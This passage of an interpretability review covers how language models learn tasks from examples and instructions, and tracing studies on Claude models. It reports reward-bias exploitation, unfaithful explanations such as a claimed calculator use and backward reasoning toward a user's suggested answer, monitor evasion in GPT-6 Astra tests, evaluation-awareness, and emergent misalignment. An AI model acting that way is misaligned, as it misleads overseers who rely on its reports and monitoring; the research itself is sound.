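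Davidson and colleagues extended function vectors to instructions. Todd and colleagues had scored attention heads on prompts with shuffled examples. An instruction has no pairs to shuffle, so Davidson and colleagues replaced it with uninformative text of similar length and probability, such as a passage from Wikipedia or an instruction for another task. They kept the rest of the method the same, building the vector from the top 20 heads. In the best models, adding this vector to a prompt with neither examples nor instructions raised accuracy from under 20% to over 50%.

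Examples and instructions mostly relied on different attention heads. The 20 heads for examples and the 20 for instructions had seven in common in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B. But the mechanisms are not entirely separate, since two random groups of 20 from Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average.

Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone. For some models, however, adding the same vector twice helped about as much, so part of the gain came from the larger magnitude of the addition rather than from extra information.

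Post-training changed neither the number of shared heads nor the similarity, in those heads, between activity on examples and activity on instructions. Davidson and colleagues infer that post-training leaves the heads for examples unchanged and adds another route for instructions. The evidence is indirect. Both measures compare examples with instructions within one version of a model, so they could miss a change in how the heads process examples.

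The team also inserted instruction vectors from post-trained models into the corresponding base models. In three base models, the vectors raised accuracy nearly as high as they did in the post-trained versions, but in the Llama 3.2 models they had little effect or lowered accuracy slightly. The three base models could evidently use the vectors once they had them, so post-training may have mainly taught them to compute the vectors from an instruction.

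OLMo-2 7B is available at several stages of post-training, so researchers could test when instruction vectors become more effective. They improved after supervised training on sample answers, and again after training on people's preferences between answers. The final stage of reinforcement learning made little difference. Assistants trained to reason at length may go through far more reinforcement learning, so this last result may not apply to them.

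If a system prompt and a set of examples specify the same task, an assistant may have two partly separate ways to identify it, so a shift that disrupts one could leave the other working. Davidson and colleagues combined vectors only for the same task, so their results don't show what happens when the two conflict. They also warn that the differences between these two ways make it harder to monitor which task a model has inferred. A monitor built from example prompts might miss the same task when a user states it as an instruction.

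There is some older evidence that post-training makes models favour prior knowledge over examples, since instruction-tuned versions of PaLM followed flipped labels less than the base version did. If the attention heads that process examples survive post-training, information from the examples could still be present in the model but be overridden by prior knowledge later in the network. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on a closed assistant because they don't have its base version.

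### Tracing Claude 3.5 Haiku

The developer of a closed model can still examine its internals. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

Individual neurons in a language model often serve many unrelated functions, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for the feedforward layers, made of 30 million features. Few of these are active at once, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. For each prompt, the researchers calculated how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the answer, then drew the strongest links as a graph. Because the graph describes the substitute, they checked its main links by changing features in Claude itself. For the prompt "the capital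 of the state containing Dallas is", replacing the Texas features with California features changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

Lindsey and colleagues found that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts, and they estimate that even a successful graph captures only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved, so the result doesn't mean that the graphs explained a quarter of the model's behaviour.

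The method also had a gap that matters for in-context learning. It took the attention shares from the original model and treated them as fixed, so a graph could show that one word had influenced the answer without showing why the heads had attended to that word. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of this gap. They wrote the residual stream at each position as a sum of features. Apart from bias and error terms, a head's score for attending from one position to another is then

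$$\text{score}=\sum_{a,b}x_a\,y_b\;u_a^{\top}W_{\mathrm{QK}}\,u_b$$

Here $x_a$ is the strength of feature *a* at the attending position, $y_b$ is the strength of feature *b* at the other position, the *u*'s are the features' directions, and $W_{\mathrm{QK}}$ is the head's comparison matrix. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features.

The researchers applied this method to a case of copying. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude continues with "Sally". The circuit had the same two steps as in a tiny network, but the heads in the second step matched names in general, and the names of aunts and uncles in particular, rather than only identical words. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from this comparison, Claude stopped repeating "Sally" and gave common names for aunts instead.

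Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect that other heads otherwise compensate, as in the self-repair seen in smaller models.

Copying that depends on categories could fail on nonsense symbols, which belong to no category. Claude 3.5 Haiku probably has other heads for such cases. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found induction heads throughout the model. The early ones often copied literally, while later ones made looser matches across languages, between antonyms or between the first items of two lists. One head linked the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", because the words rhyme, and predicted another line break. The loose matching affected only which position the head attended to, and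 the head then copied the item there as an ordinary induction head would.

Luger and colleagues also found that a head's behaviour on varied text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. Earlier work had identified one head as measuring the width of lines. On ordinary text, the same head also joined the parts of long words and linked the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". In individual examples, it seemed to do this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when they tested each year in a fixed prompt, its attention was strong only up to 1986. Labels such as "function-vector head" also come from narrow tests, so they may describe only part of what those heads do in an assistant.

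None of this work traces how Claude learns a new task from worked examples, and Kamath and colleagues list in-context learning as a subject for later study. The closest case is a table of astronomical observations, where the earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. For an observation that began at minute 6, the model predicted an end at minute 45. A feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was active during this prediction. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in plain sums and in journal citations. In one citation, replacing it with the feature for adding two numbers that both end in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

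The addition feature therefore works in formats that look nothing like a sum. But before the feature can help with the table, the model has to infer from the earlier rows that it should add, and how much. In-context learning requires both steps, but Lindsey and colleagues traced only the addition and left open how the model infers the rule.

Their study of a different model shows that the chat format can matter as well. Anthropic had trained this model to exploit known biases in the automatic scoring used during post-training. One feature related to those biases was active in all 100 short prompts when the researchers formatted them as a conversation with an assistant, but in only one without that format. The size of the difference may not be typical, because the model was built to have an unusual goal. The result is still a reason to repeat experiments on bare lists of examples with the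 same lists inside a conversation.

### Self-reports and written reasoning

An easier way to study an assistant would be to ask it how it reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared one such explanation with a trace of the model's computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59 using two main pathways. One produced an estimate near 92, and the other computed the sum's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together, they gave 95.

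When the researchers asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for that answer contained the same features as before and no sign of carrying. The graphs are incomplete, so Claude may have used a carrying step that they don't show, but the two pathways explain the answer without one. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

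A model could misdescribe its use of examples in the same way. Given "1+1=3, 2+2=5", it might correctly report that each answer is one more than the true sum. That describes the rule but not the procedure the model used to apply it, which could have been recognising a stored pattern, estimating the shift from the examples, or a combination of the two.

Reasoning written before the answer is different, because the model can read it and use it. Even so, the text may not reflect how the model arrived at each step. Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases:

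- To find the square root of 0.64, Claude wrote that it was using the square root of 64, and the graph showed that it was.
- Asked for a calculation that required the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation.
- When the user suggested an answer of 4 to the same kind of problem, Claude worked backwards. The last step was to multiply by 5, so it gave the cosine as 0.8.

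In the last case, changing the suggested answer consistently changed the reasoning to end at the new suggestion. The text alone looked like a forward calculation. The researchers could not explain why the model used the suggestion, because their method did not yet trace the causes of attention.

Editing a model's written reasoning is a better way to test whether the model uses it than reading it is. If changing an intermediate result changes the final answer, the model was using that result. The test doesn't show how the model produced the result, or whether other information in the prompt also influenced the answer. Reading may also become less informative as models change. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, although this finding comes largely from tests in which the model was instructed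 to evade monitoring.

### Information a model can use but not report

A model's report may leave out its procedure because the relevant information was never in a form that it could put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) investigates this in newer Anthropic models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an internal state makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position *t*, the lens uses the average effect of a small change there on the final layer:

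$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average covers 1,000 prompts, every position *t*, and every position *t′* at or after *t*. Multiplying a residual stream by $J_\ell$ and passing the result through the output layer gives a ranked list of words.

Researchers previously tried to read function vectors and task vectors by passing them straight to the output layer, which assumes every layer represents information in the same way. The Jacobian lens corrects for changes in representation between layers. Some vectors that looked incoherent under the simpler method might therefore be readable with the lens, but others may contain information the model can't readily express.

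At any moment, only a few words are strongly present in the lens. They never accounted for more than 10% of the residual stream's variance, but they had a large effect on some answers. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate fact, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

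The researchers also tested whether any other representation of the intermediate fact could have the same effect. They found a vector for each fact without using the lens, then split it into the part that the lens could express and the remainder. Swapping the expressible part changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder, which contained most of the variance, changed it as intended in 28%. When they prevented the remainder from affecting the expressible part in later layers, the success rate for swapping the remainder fell to 6%.

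Other tasks did not depend on this expressible part. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Results were similar across eight passages. The model needed information about the language for both tasks, but used a different representation of it to continue the text.

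In another experiment, a model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width. It broke the lines at about the right place, yet the lens showed almost no numbers. When the researchers asked how many characters a line contained, the lens showed numbers, and changing them changed the answer. Asking a model to explain itself may therefore put information into a reportable form that the information did not have while the model was doing the task.

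If a model continues a list of examples the way it continues a Spanish passage, it might apply a rule that it can't name at the time. If it has to use the rule in a further step of reasoning, it may need to be able to express the rule. These experiments don't show which of these applies to worked examples. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and many rules can't be named in one token.

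Post-trained models also differed from base models in that the lens showed signs of the assistant's reactions, such as empathy or concern about safety, while the model was still reading the user's message. An assistant may therefore assess a set of examples before it reaches the query, as well as extract the task from them. It may do the same with tool outputs. In one case, the lens showed that Sonnet 4.5 had flagged suspicious search results as a prompt injection, meaning text planted to give the model unauthorised instructions.

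Tests can trigger such assessments too. In some safety evaluations, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens, and removing these representations sometimes led the model to behave harmfully when it otherwise had not. Prompts with invented rules and nonsense labels also look artificial. If an assistant treats them as tests, it may behave differently on them than on unfamiliar examples from real users.

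### Narrow examples and broad behaviour

Examples might also influence behaviour far beyond the task they illustrate. Evidence for this comes from fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights. An assistant fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code may praise dictators or recommend crimes when asked unrelated questions. The effect largely disappears if the training data present the same code as material for a security course.

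*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces emergent misalignment to a small set of residual-stream directions that exist before fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned on each of four unrelated kinds of harmful data used these directions. The table shows how often models gave broadly misaligned answers.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the harmful data | 27.7% |
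| Fine-tuning with the directions removed from the residual stream | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning with the directions removed from the weight updates | 26.6% |
| No fine-tuning, directions added to the residual stream | Up to 45.4% |

The last row resembles the function-vector experiments because in both, adding a vector brings out behaviour the model could already produce. A prompt can also change the residual stream without changing the weights, so harmful examples in a prompt might activate the same directions. But the percentages come from fine-tuning and from vectors the researchers added, so they don't measure how often a few examples would have this effect or whether a current assistant would be susceptible.

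A model that copies exactly could reproduce insecure code from the examples, but copying would not supply an opinion about dictators. A rule fitted only to programming requests would not apply to a question about history, though a model could also fit the broader rule "give a harmful answer". Of the three procedures, recognition is the simplest way to explain a broad change. The model could infer what kind of author writes such code, then answer other questions as that author would.

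Under Bayes' rule, a few examples of insecure code might be enough to make a malicious author more likely than an ordinary one. Suppose the model initially gives a malicious author a probability of 1 in 1,000, and each insecure example is three times as likely to come from a malicious author as from an ordinary one. After seven examples, the odds are 3⁷ to 999, or about 2.2 to 1 in favour of the malicious author. If a note about a security course reduces the ratio for each example from 3 to 1.1, it takes 73 examples to reach even odds. These numbers are invented, and language models don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the calculation shows why the framing could matter more than the code itself.

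Researchers could test this by giving an assistant the same code with and without the note about a security course, then asking unrelated questions. The note should have little effect on exact copying of the code but should make recognition of a malicious author much weaker. Outsiders could run this test on a closed assistant because it needs only the answers. Testing whether the examples act through the same directions as fine-tuning would require access to the model's internal activations, because someone would have to remove those directions while the model reads the prompt.
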